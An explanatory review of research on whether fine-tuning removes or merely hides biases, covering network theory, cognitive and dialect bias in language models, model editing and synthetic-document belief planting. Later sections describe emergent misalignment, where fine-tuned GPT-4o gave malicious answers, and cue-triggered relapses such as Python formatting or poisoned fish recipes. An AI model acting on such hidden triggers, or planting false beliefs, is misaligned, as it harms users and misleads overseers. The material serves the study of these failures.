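|tanh(importance for bias / importance for diagnosis)|

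after rescaling both measures. A weight that is twice as important for the bias gets 96 per cent of its normal update, while one that is a tenth as important gets 10 per cent. SWiFT uses these updates to train the earlier layers mainly on the fairness penalty. It then resets the last-layer weights that contribute most to the bias and retrains that layer, mainly on the diagnosis.

SWiFT had the smallest gaps in the table without reducing accuracy. But it wasn't the best method in every comparison in the paper, and it requires the developer to know which attribute to correct and to have labels for it.

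### What a network inherits from pretraining

Recent theory offers an explanation for why gradient descent may leave an inherited shortcut in place. It uses diagonal linear networks, which give each feature its own pair of weights, u and v. The feature's overall weight is their product:

β = u·v

The slope for u is v times the slope for β, and the slope for v is u times the slope for β, so in small steps β changes at a rate proportional to u² + v². If u and v are both 1, β changes 10,000 times as fast as when they are both 0.01. A feature that pretraining has already strengthened therefore responds to new data much faster than one it left near zero.

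Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, worked out which solution fine-tuning selects when several fit the new data perfectly. In the limit where u and v become equal in size for features that start at zero, training favours the solution with the lowest total cost. The cost of each feature is

- |β| if pretraining left the feature at zero
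- |β| − sign(β₀)·β if the feature started with an inherited weight β₀

Suppose the background weight starts at +3. Ending at +0.1 or +10 adds no penalty because the sign stays the same, but ending at −1 adds a penalty of 2. The starting sign therefore matters more than the starting size, which affects only a smaller correction to the penalty.

This preference helps fine-tuning when pretraining found the right features, because the network needs less data to learn how strongly to use them. But it applies equally to useful features and shortcuts. It doesn't favor reducing an inherited background weight from +3 to zero, so it doesn't push the network to drop the shortcut.

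Fine-tuning on the new data may still remove the shortcut. Declèves and colleagues prove that, with enough examples and no noise, fine-tuning recovers the correct weights and removes inherited false features. With noisy data, they prove that training can find all the real features before it adds any new false ones, provided the developer stops it at the right time. Inherited false features can still remain, however, and in general more data doesn't fix this.

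An explicit penalty can keep pushing such features towards zero. In Yan and colleagues' skin-tone tests, balanced fine-tuning with a fairness penalty left smaller gaps than balanced fine-tuning alone. That penalty differs from the one in the theory. The theory also assumes that features vary independently and that the network is linear, but real networks compute the background and the bird's shape with many of the same weights.

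Pretraining doesn't always have such a strong influence. In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) found cases where it had no influence on the solution that fine-tuning selected. They studied similar networks but reset their overall output to zero before fine-tuning, so inherited signs had no effect. The size of the weights before pretraining, and how it differed between layers, determined how much a network later reused its features. Smaller starting weights in the earlier layers let the network reuse old features and also refine them. These initial weight sizes also affected how well larger image networks and small transformers performed on new examples.

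If pretraining missed the real feature, the earlier layers have to learn it. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, prove that a simple non-linear network can learn one missing feature while keeping the others, if its output layer trains much faster than its hidden layer. All the old features in their model are useful, so the proof doesn't cover shortcuts. But it is a reason to train the earlier layers slowly instead of freezing them when a classifier never learned the shape of a waterbird.

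## Whether fine-tuning removes a language model's bias or covers it

A language model may stop giving biased answers after fine-tuning because fine-tuning removed the bias, or because it changed only the model's answers to certain kinds of prompt. Image classifiers can keep a shortcut after training on balanced data. A language model can express a bias in many more ways than an image classifier can, so it needs a wider range of tests.

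Suppose a model's reference letters praised male surgeons for their skill and female surgeons for their kindness. After fine-tuning, the model answers "no" when asked whether men make better surgeons. That question is a direct test, and it probably resembles the training examples. An indirect test would be to request the letters again, without mentioning fairness, and compare how they describe men and women.

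Researchers can also look inside the network for a pattern that represents the stereotype, then strengthen or weaken it and check whether the letters change. Finding the pattern alone doesn't show that the bias remains, because a model also needs one to understand a sentence about prejudice.

Another test is to train the model on something unrelated, such as recipes. If the old letters come back after a few training steps, the model had probably kept most of the bias. A model that never had the bias should be trained on the same recipes for comparison, in case the recipe training causes problems of its own.

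A model that passed all these tests would very likely have lost the bias. Most studies run only one of them.

### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, asked whether a language model's errors of judgement come from pretraining or fine-tuning. They used two base models whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction datasets: OLMo-7B on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations, and T5-11B on Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each base model on each dataset. They ran every combination with three random seeds, which vary the order of the training data and the starting values of the weights LoRA adds.

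They then tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases by comparing answers to a neutral and a loaded version of the same question. In the test for anchoring, the model plays a manager who must decide how much testing equipment to allocate to a new procedure. The loaded version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. Scores run from −1 to 1. A positive score means the answers shifted the way people's answers tend to, and zero means no systematic shift.

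The table shows some of the scores, averaged over the three seeds. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds believable.

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity bias | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
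| Stereotyping | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

The framing effect and belief bias depend almost entirely on the base model. Belief bias, for instance, was negative in all six OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models. Negativity bias seems to depend more on the dataset, but its scores are noisy. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2, for example, scored −0.68, −0.03 and 0.10. Stereotyping was close to zero on average for every combination of base model and dataset, so the experiment provides little evidence about social bias.

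To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measured how well the points formed groups. One of their measures was the silhouette score, which is calculated for each model and then averaged:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's average distance from the other members of its group, and b is its average distance from the members of the other group. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near zero means overlapping groups. Grouping the models by base model gave 0.104, grouping them by dataset gave 0.028, and random groups gave 0.014. When each model had a separate score for every test scenario, the same groupings gave 0.066, 0.034 and 0.006.

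The base model therefore mattered more than the dataset, but 0.104 is still a low score. Models that shared a base were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases.

LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, which might have exaggerated the influence of the base model. But Itzhak and colleagues found a similar pattern in six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. Grouping these six by base model gave a silhouette score of 0.096, compared with 0.014 for grouping by dataset.

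OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as in pretraining data, so the experiment can't trace a bias to the text they learned from. The results suggest that a developer can't expect a cognitive bias to disappear after a switch from one general instruction dataset to another. Neither Tulu-2 nor Flan was chosen to correct the bias, so the results don't measure how it would respond to examples that were.

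### Little bias before fine-tuning

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases, but the base models showed hardly any bias on the three measures for which the paper gives scores from before fine-tuning. The "after" columns below are for the original developers' fine-tuned versions. The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over an uncertain one with a higher value.

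| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning appears to have created most of the bias. Itzhak and colleagues reconcile this with their conclusion by distinguishing the latent bias that pretraining puts into the network from the bias observed in its answers. They say fine-tuning brings out the latent bias, but they assume this in setting up the experiment and never measure the latent bias directly.

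The low bias scores don't prove that the base models were unbiased either, because those models may have been answering almost at random. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question, OLMo scored 28.6 per cent and T5 23.0 per cent before fine-tuning, close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. A model that picks answers at random gets a bias score of about zero whatever its weights contain. Comparing the probabilities that a base model gives to each answer would be more informative, as would putting a few worked examples in the prompt so that the model can follow the format.

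Fine-tuning also strongly affected the size of the biases. The developers' version of T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, while the versions that Itzhak and colleagues trained on a sample of the same dataset averaged 0.10. The base model seems to influence which biases emerge during fine-tuning, and in which direction, but that is a weaker claim than saying the biases existed before fine-tuning.

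### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason to expect fine-tuning to be superficial. The reason is elasticity, their term for a fine-tuned model's tendency to return towards its pretrained behaviour when it is trained further.

Their argument treats a language model as a way of compressing text. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to store, so a lower loss means better compression. Suppose a model learns from a large pretraining dataset, a smaller fine-tuning dataset and a very small third dataset that disturbs it. Let k be the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the fine-tuning data. Ji and colleagues prove that, as the third dataset grows,

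change on fine-tuning data ∝ k × change on pretraining data

They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where each spring's stiffness represents the size of a dataset. The same force acts on both springs, so the less stiff one stretches further. The largest K2-Horizon model had about 50 times as much pretraining data as fine-tuning data, so a small disturbance should affect what it learned in fine-tuning much more than what it learned in pretraining.

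The size of this difference depends on a constant that the proportion leaves out. Ji and colleagues assume the probabilities of different texts follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few texts are very common and most are rare, and a parameter α sets how quickly the probabilities fall off. Dividing the two rates of change in their proof gives (k + α²)/(α² − 1). With k = 50, the fine-tuned behaviour changes 18 times as fast if α is 2, but only about three times as fast if α is 5. Their proof assumes α is large, and they list the choice of distribution as the theory's main limitation.

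A bigger problem is that the theorem covers a model trained on all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. In the one-weight model, the old records outweighed the new ones only when the developer refitted the model on both together. Only experiments can therefore show whether fine-tuned models are elastic.

### Is going back easier than going forward?

Ji and colleagues first tested whether a model moves more easily towards its earlier state than away from it. They fine-tuned Llama models on three datasets, dividing each dataset into thirds and saving the model after each third. They then had the saved models answer new prompts. In the forward direction, they trained an earlier saved model on a later one's answers, and in the backward direction they did the reverse.

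The training loss was lower in the backward direction in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models, three datasets and three pairs of versions. This consistency is impressive, though the comparisons overlap. The difference ranged from 0.0961 (0.2268 against 0.3229) to 0.0002 (0.1719 against 0.1721), and a gap as small as the latter could easily disappear with another random seed.

Even the large gaps could arise because the two directions use different training answers, some of which are easier to predict than others. If the earlier version writes simpler or more repetitive text, a model trained on that text will reach a lower loss even if it has no tendency to go back. A fairer comparison would measure how much training each version needs before it behaves like the other. The experiment also compares partly fine-tuned models only with each other, so it doesn't measure a return to the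 base model.

### The film-review test

In the next experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 positive film reviews from IMDb. They then trained each version on between 100 and 2,000 negative ones. To test a model, they gave it the first few words of a review, let it write the rest, and used a separate classifier to count how many of the completed reviews were positive.

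The models trained on a larger number of positive reviews wrote reviews that were more positive at first. But when training on negative reviews began, their scores fell faster and ended up lower than those of models that had seen fewer positive reviews. The scores then levelled off. Ji and colleagues call the fast drop "rebound" and attribute the levelling off to the model's resistance to moving far from its pretrained behaviour.

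Elasticity isn't needed to explain the fast drop. Surprising examples cause larger updates, so a model that confidently predicts praise changes more after a negative review than an undecided model does. But that can't explain why the most positive models ended up lowest. In the one-weight model, training two copies on the same data with small steps never changes which copy has the higher prediction. Something else must have changed during the longer training on positive reviews. One candidate is a pull back towards pretraining, and another is that the network became more sensitive to any later change.

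The drop was also faster in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and in TinyLlama snapshots with more pretraining. The TinyLlama result fits elasticity, but it also fits the finding by Springer and colleagues that longer pretraining makes a model more fragile.

The same pattern appeared when the model learned from negative reviews first and positive reviews second, so rebound doesn't depend on which tone the model learned first.

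None of this shows that the original behaviour returns by itself, because the second round of training explicitly taught the opposite tone. Earlier work that Ji and colleagues cite is closer to the recipe test. It found that fine-tuning on harmless datasets sometimes weakened a model's safety training. A developer who corrects a bias and then fine-tunes the model for another purpose should test for the bias again.

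### Prejudice that direct questions miss

Some of the best-known evidence that a bias can remain in a model that gives acceptable answers concerns dialect. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how models judge people who write in African American English and people who write in Standard American English. The prompts contained samples of the two dialects but never mentioned race.

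The models described African Americans fairly positively when asked about them directly. But when dialect was the only clue to a speaker's race, they associated the speaker with much more negative traits, and were more likely to match the speaker with a less prestigious job or to recommend a criminal conviction. Training on human feedback improved the answers to direct questions without removing the prejudice against the dialect, so the gap between the two widened.

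This is a clear failure of the indirect test, but "covering" may not be the right word. If the human feedback mostly concerned explicit statements about race, it never contradicted the association with dialect. The correction failed to spread, as a correction about the Great Wall can fail to spread from quiz questions to children's stories. Contrary data about dialect might therefore work where contrary data about race did not.

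Xuechunzi Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap using methods from psychology. They tested eight models that developers had trained to follow human values. In one test, the models paired names or groups with words, much as people do in the Implicit Association Test. In another, they chose between two candidates instead of judging each one separately. The models showed stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health that direct questions tended to miss. The study tested finished models, so it can't show whether fine-tuning had reduced the stereotypes or left them as they were.

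Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. The results are a good reason to use indirect tests on a model released in 2026, but they aren't evidence that it has the same prejudices.

### When the fine-tuning data seems to matter more

Research on classifiers has led some people to the opposite conclusion, that a developer should worry mainly about the fine-tuning data. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, studied BERT, an early Google language model with about 110 million parameters. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies, after deleting the pronouns. For each occupation, they measured bias as

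share of women correctly identified / share of men correctly identified

A ratio below 1 for surgeons means the classifier recognises female surgeons less often than male ones. Baksi and colleagues compared this ratio with two possible causes: how strongly BERT already linked the occupation with "she" or "he", and the proportion of women among the biographies for that occupation. In a regression, the proportion of women had the larger coefficient. Adding random noise to the weights that represent words in BERT also left the classifier's bias about the same.

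The regression only weakly supports the paper's title. One variable is a difference in log-probabilities and the other is a proportion, so the sizes of their coefficients aren't directly comparable. The two variables also overlap, because the web text used in pretraining and the biographies both reflect who does which job.

The researchers tried to correct the bias by discarding biographies until every occupation had equal numbers of men and women, but the pretrained model's bias hardly changed. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that even slight changes in how often words occur together in the fine-tuning data have a significant effect.

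Deleting the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to the pronouns did reduce the bias in every occupation. However, this hides a person's gender from the classifier rather than teaching it to ignore gender, so the bias might return if other clues to gender remained in a new biography.

Baksi and colleagues also trained BERT to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia discussion pages. To stop it from treating words such as "gay" as signs of toxicity, they deleted mentions of those words from the fine-tuning data. This helped only when the network started from random weights. The pretrained version classified the single word "gay" as toxic, which they attribute to how people use the word on the web.

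So the paper's best evidence supports the view that pretrained associations persist. As with the yellow squares, a bias can survive fine-tuning when the data never contains the cue. Adding many harmless comments that contain the word would better test whether contrary data can remove the bias.

### A tendency that disappeared in 35 steps

One reversal involved a tendency that researchers had themselves trained into a model. Earlier work had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure computer code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In one case, a model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank when a user asked how to make money quickly.

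In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took a version of GPT-4o trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the model had almost stopped giving malicious answers on their main test. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate of malicious answers to 0.5 per cent, even though the advice had nothing to do with code.

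Retraining on health advice didn't remove all the bad behaviour. At the end of training, the model was still more likely to write insecure code than the model retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps. Wang and colleagues warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't mean that light fine-tuning can fix every bad tendency.

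They also examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. One feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining data. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. They propose that pretraining taught the model to imitate many kinds of character, and that fine-tuning on bad code or advice made a few of the nastier ones more active.

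This kind of internal test can detect a problem before it appears in a model's answers. In models trained on data that was 5 per cent bad, the feature was more active than usual, but none of the answers were malicious.

### Did the tendency really go away?

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated the reversal with a tougher test. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The model gave almost no malicious answers to the standard questions. When they asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training data, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 per cent, compared with zero for GPT-4o without the fine-tuning.

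That is a small trace of the old tendency. Mixing good and bad examples in a single round of training left a much larger one. When 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to less than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions but 22.3 per cent of those with the Python format. The network could fit both kinds of example without compromise because the presence of code distinguished them.

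A subtle cue can bring out the bias. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on a mix of normal recipes and fish recipes that contained poison. The model answered normally when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but gave malicious answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip. A developer testing for a leftover bias should therefore include prompts that resemble the data the bias came from.

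Other papers from 2026 disagree about how easy the reversal is. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found low misalignment after most kinds of corrective training in three open models, whether or not the corrective data matched the source of the problem. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of good examples also seemed to fix the model almost at once, but this depended largely on differences in response length. When the lengths were similar, researchers could repeatedly misalign and realign the same model, which suggests the corrective training left it easy to misalign again.

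Emergent misalignment may also be an unusual case. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Stopping the fine-tuning early usually prevented it, because the models learned the intended task before they began giving malicious answers.

A single score can also miss bias that remains after fine-tuning. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tracked eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that models with similar overall rates could behave very differently. The average might therefore fall while one kind of bad behaviour hardly changes.

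### Are late-learned tendencies easier to undo?

GPT-4o recovered quickly, whereas the cognitive biases in OLMo and T5 persisted. One possible explanation is that what a model learns last is easiest to remove. This is somewhat plausible, because the insecure code amounted to 6,000 examples, while a stereotype in web text may have had support from millions of sentences. Elasticity also predicts that a tendency learned from a small dataset will be fragile.

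But the comparison isn't fair, because GPT-4o was fine-tuned on data chosen to contradict its biases, while OLMo and T5 were fine-tuned on general instructions. The biases and the models also differed. A proper experiment would introduce the same bias early in the training of one copy of a model and late in the training of another, using the same number of examples, and then apply the same correction to both.

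GPT-4o's tendency may have been learned before fine-tuning. If Wang and colleagues are right, fine-tuning made existing features more active. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in four open models to web stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those stories didn't reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers derived from them did. The features seem to come from pretraining, while the format of the later data affects whether they influence the model's answers. Corrective training may then only make the features less active again, which would explain the fast recovery and the repeated relapses.

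If tendencies learned late in training are easier to undo, a bias learned late would be easier to correct, but the correction would also be easier to undo, because it is usually the last thing the model learned.

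## Correcting single facts by editing weights or training on synthetic documents

A false fact is the easiest kind of learned bias to target, because a developer knows which answer is wrong and what should replace it. Model editing tries to replace that answer by changing a few weights. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on thousands of machine-generated documents, all written as if the new fact were true.

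Weight editing scores almost perfectly on its usual benchmarks, but the new answers often don't carry over to related questions, and models break down after enough edits. Training on synthetic documents takes much more computation per fact but usually produces a more robust change. Most of this evidence comes from planting falsehoods in models that had the right answer, which differs somewhat from correcting an error.

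### A layer as a store of facts

To edit a fact, a developer first needs to know which weights produce it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for these weights in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle". Then they added random noise to the numbers that represent the subject's name, which often stopped the model from giving the right answer. They restored the original internal state at one point in the network at a time to see which points recovered the answer.

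Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLP blocks in the middle layers contributed most of this effect.

Meng and colleagues concluded that these blocks work like a store of keys and values. The first half of an MLP block turns its input into a list of numbers called the key, which here represents the subject. The second half multiplies the key by a table of weights, W, to produce the value, which holds what the model has learned about the subject. If this is right, a developer can change a fact by changing W so that the same key produces a different value.

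### One edit, worked by hand

Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), replaces W with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

- k\* is the subject's key, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name.
- v\* is the new value. Gradient descent finds a value that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing the model's general description of the subject.
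- v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the new value and the one that W produces now.
- C records which keys are common in ordinary text. It equals KKᵀ, where K is a large collection of keys. According to *Navigating the Dual Facets* (2024), ROME computes it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text.
- The raised ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so the product of Λ and the row is a table the same shape as W. Every row of that table is a multiple of the same row, which is what "rank-one" means.

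Suppose W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the subject's key is (1, 1). The current value is (2, 1), and the developer wants (2, 3), so the gap is (0, 2). Ordinary text produces the key (1, 0) nine times as often as (0, 1), so C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

C⁻¹k\* is then (1/9, 1), and its dot product with k\* is 10/9. Dividing the gap by 10/9 gives Λ = (0, 1.8). Multiplying Λ by the row (1/9, 1) gives a table with the rows (0, 0) and (0.2, 1.8). ROME adds this table to W.

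| Method | Rows of the new W | Value for the subject (1, 1) | Value for the common key (1, 0) | Value for the rare key (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (2, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Update that ignores C | (2, 0), (1, 2) | (2, 3) | (2, 1) | (0, 2) |
| ROME | (2, 0), (0.2, 2.8) | (2, 3) | (2, 0.2) | (0, 2.8) |
| Null-space projection | (2, 0), (0, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 0) | (0, 3) |

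All three updates give the subject exactly its new value. Compared with an update that ignores C, ROME damages the common key less and the rare key more. This is sensible if the aim is to keep the average damage low, but it gives rarely mentioned facts little protection.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100 per cent of cases, and in 96.4 per cent when they reworded the prompt. They also tested similar subjects for which the old answer was still right. The model gave the right answer the higher probability for 75.4 per cent of these, compared with 78.1 per cent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did about as well on the edited prompt, but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4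 per cent.

### Protecting other facts

ROME edits one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, solves for a batch of keys and values together and spreads the change over several layers, so it can insert thousands of facts in one pass.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds stricter protection for existing knowledge. It collects a sample of keys that the edit should leave alone and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, called their null space. It then allows changes only in those directions. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe the method as choosing the change Δ that minimises

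‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

P is the table that restricts Δ to the null space. K₁ and V₁ are the new keys and values, and Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits. The formula balances fitting the new facts against preserving earlier edits, and λ sets an extra penalty on large changes.

The last row of the table shows the result when only (1, 0) is protected, ignoring the λ penalty. The value for (1, 0) doesn't change, while the value for the unprotected key (0, 1) changes more than under ROME. If the developer protected both keys, the null space would contain only the zero vector and no edit would be possible. Real layers have thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room for edits, but still a finite amount.

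### Consequences that don't follow

If the Space Needle were in Paris, a visitor would need euros to buy a ticket. Researchers call such consequences of a changed fact "ripple effects", a term from a 2023 paper by Roi Cohen and colleagues on testing edited models for them.

A ROME edit fails to change even some very close consequences of the edited fact. Meng and colleagues explain that a model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits. One edit isn't enough because it changes the value for one key, and the reversed sentence starts with a different subject, which has a different key. A developer could add an edit for each consequence, but would have to think of them all.

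### Realistic questions

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model got wrong from three standard question-answering datasets and edited in the right answers one at a time. Across six editing methods, Llama-2-7b-chat then answered 38.5 per cent of the questions correctly, whereas the usual tests of editing give a success rate of about 96 per cent.

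Most of the gap came from how earlier tests scored answers. If the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the usual test supplies each correct word before checking the next, so an early mistake can't affect the rest. It also cuts the answer off at the length of the correct one. When Yang and colleagues let an edited model stop by itself, it wrote the name over and over. In one comparison with Llama-3-8b, removing the cut-off alone lowered ROME's score from 78.3 to 55.6 per cent.

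In some of these failures, the model kept generating text when it should have stopped, so it may have learned the fact and then spoiled the answer by continuing, though a user would still get a bad answer.

Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits in a row to the same model, as a developer fixing errors over time would. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M is a fine-tuning method, MEND uses a second network to predict the weight changes, and WISE and GRACE store edits in added memory. ROME here is a repaired version of the original method.

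| Method | Success after a single edit | Success after 1,000 edits | Unrelated answers preserved after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
| ROME | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| MEND | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

No method corrected the errors while leaving the rest of the model intact. FT-M kept about half the corrections but destroyed nearly all the unrelated answers, while GRACE left everything else intact but corrected almost nothing. MEMIT did better when it applied all the edits in one batch, but with 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8b, no combination of method and batch size reached 30 per cent.

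### Thousands of edits

New edits disturb earlier ones. In another test, Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to edit Llama-3-8b in five batches of 20 questions. Success on the first batch started high but dropped sharply as they added later batches.

ROME's early problems came partly from code that handled keys inconsistently. Fixing the code prevented sudden collapse, but the survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the repaired version still loses performance slowly as edits accumulate. Akshat Gupta and colleagues (2024) found a similar decline at larger scale, which Suresh and Hariharan summarise as gradual and eventually catastrophic forgetting.

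AlphaEdit's projection was supposed to prevent this, and it helps a great deal for the first few thousand edits. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced the original results at 2,000 edits and then kept going. Their table of success rates on CounterFact includes these figures:

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2% | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
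| Llama 3 8B | 7.8% | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1% | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 15.7% | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

An edit counts as a success if the model rates the new answer as more likely than the old one, so a broken model that rated them at random would score about 50 per cent. A score of 48 per cent therefore probably doesn't mean that half the edits survived. The fluency of all four models' text also dropped sharply at 5,000 edits. GPT-J's recovery is strange, and Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether it is genuine.

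They suggest the null space may fill up. AlphaEdit computes it once, from a fixed sample of existing knowledge, and every edit then adds another key that later edits have to avoid. Other abilities declined too. By 10,000 edits, Llama 3 8B's MMLU score had fallen from about 0.6 to near 0.1.

How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's architecture. After 2,000 edits, it had a success rate of 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3 per cent on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma rescales the output of each MLP block before passing it on, which may distort the change that AlphaEdit calculated.

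These models are small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but the results give a rough limit for this kind of editing. It can handle a few thousand isolated facts in a model suited to it, on tests that measure little more than which of two answers the model ranks higher.

### Forty thousand documents about one fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning makes no attempt to find where a fact is stored. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach Llama 3.3 70B Instruct false claims, then tested how far each claim had spread through the model's behaviour. They used 24 claims in four grades of plausibility:

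- events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025
- false but conceivable events from before that date, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

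For each claim, Slocum and colleagues wrote a description several paragraphs long of a world in which it was true, with supporting details and consequences. A language model then listed types of document that might mention the claim, such as news articles and textbooks, generated 40,000 documents of these types, and revised each one. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web documents and fine-tuned Llama on the mixture with LoRA, usually one claim at a time.

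For comparison, they broke each description into single-sentence facts and inserted them with AlphaEdit. They also tried persuasive prompts, which got the model to use a claim but mostly failed when the claim was challenged.

They tested generality with tasks that depend on the claim without mentioning it. For example, to test the false claim that cakes should bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth, and they left out ambiguous responses.

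The models trained on documents applied most of the claims in all three kinds of task. Sometimes the training also affected answers to distantly related questions. For example, a model trained on a false law of gravity changed its estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. The AlphaEdit models often learned one aspect of a claim but failed to apply it elsewhere.

Slocum and colleagues next tested the model under pressure. They told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that repeated the claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Models trained on documents kept most of the claims in all three tests, except some of the blatant falsehoods, while the AlphaEdit models did poorly.

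Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues taught six claims to Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. The model changed its position on the claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

### Inside the network

A model that only acts as though a claim is true might still represent it internally as false. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier that takes the network's internal activity as input, to separate true statements from false ones on general knowledge. When they applied the probe to the claims, it classified most of the false versions as true and the original facts as false. The main exceptions were the blatant falsehoods.

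For a much harder test, they trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false and 20 true claims together. They then added 20 claims the model hadn't trained on, which made 60 in total. For each claim, they trained a new probe on the other 59 to detect false claims, and tested it on the one left out. The probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the events set after the end of the training data and three of the five conceivable events set before it.

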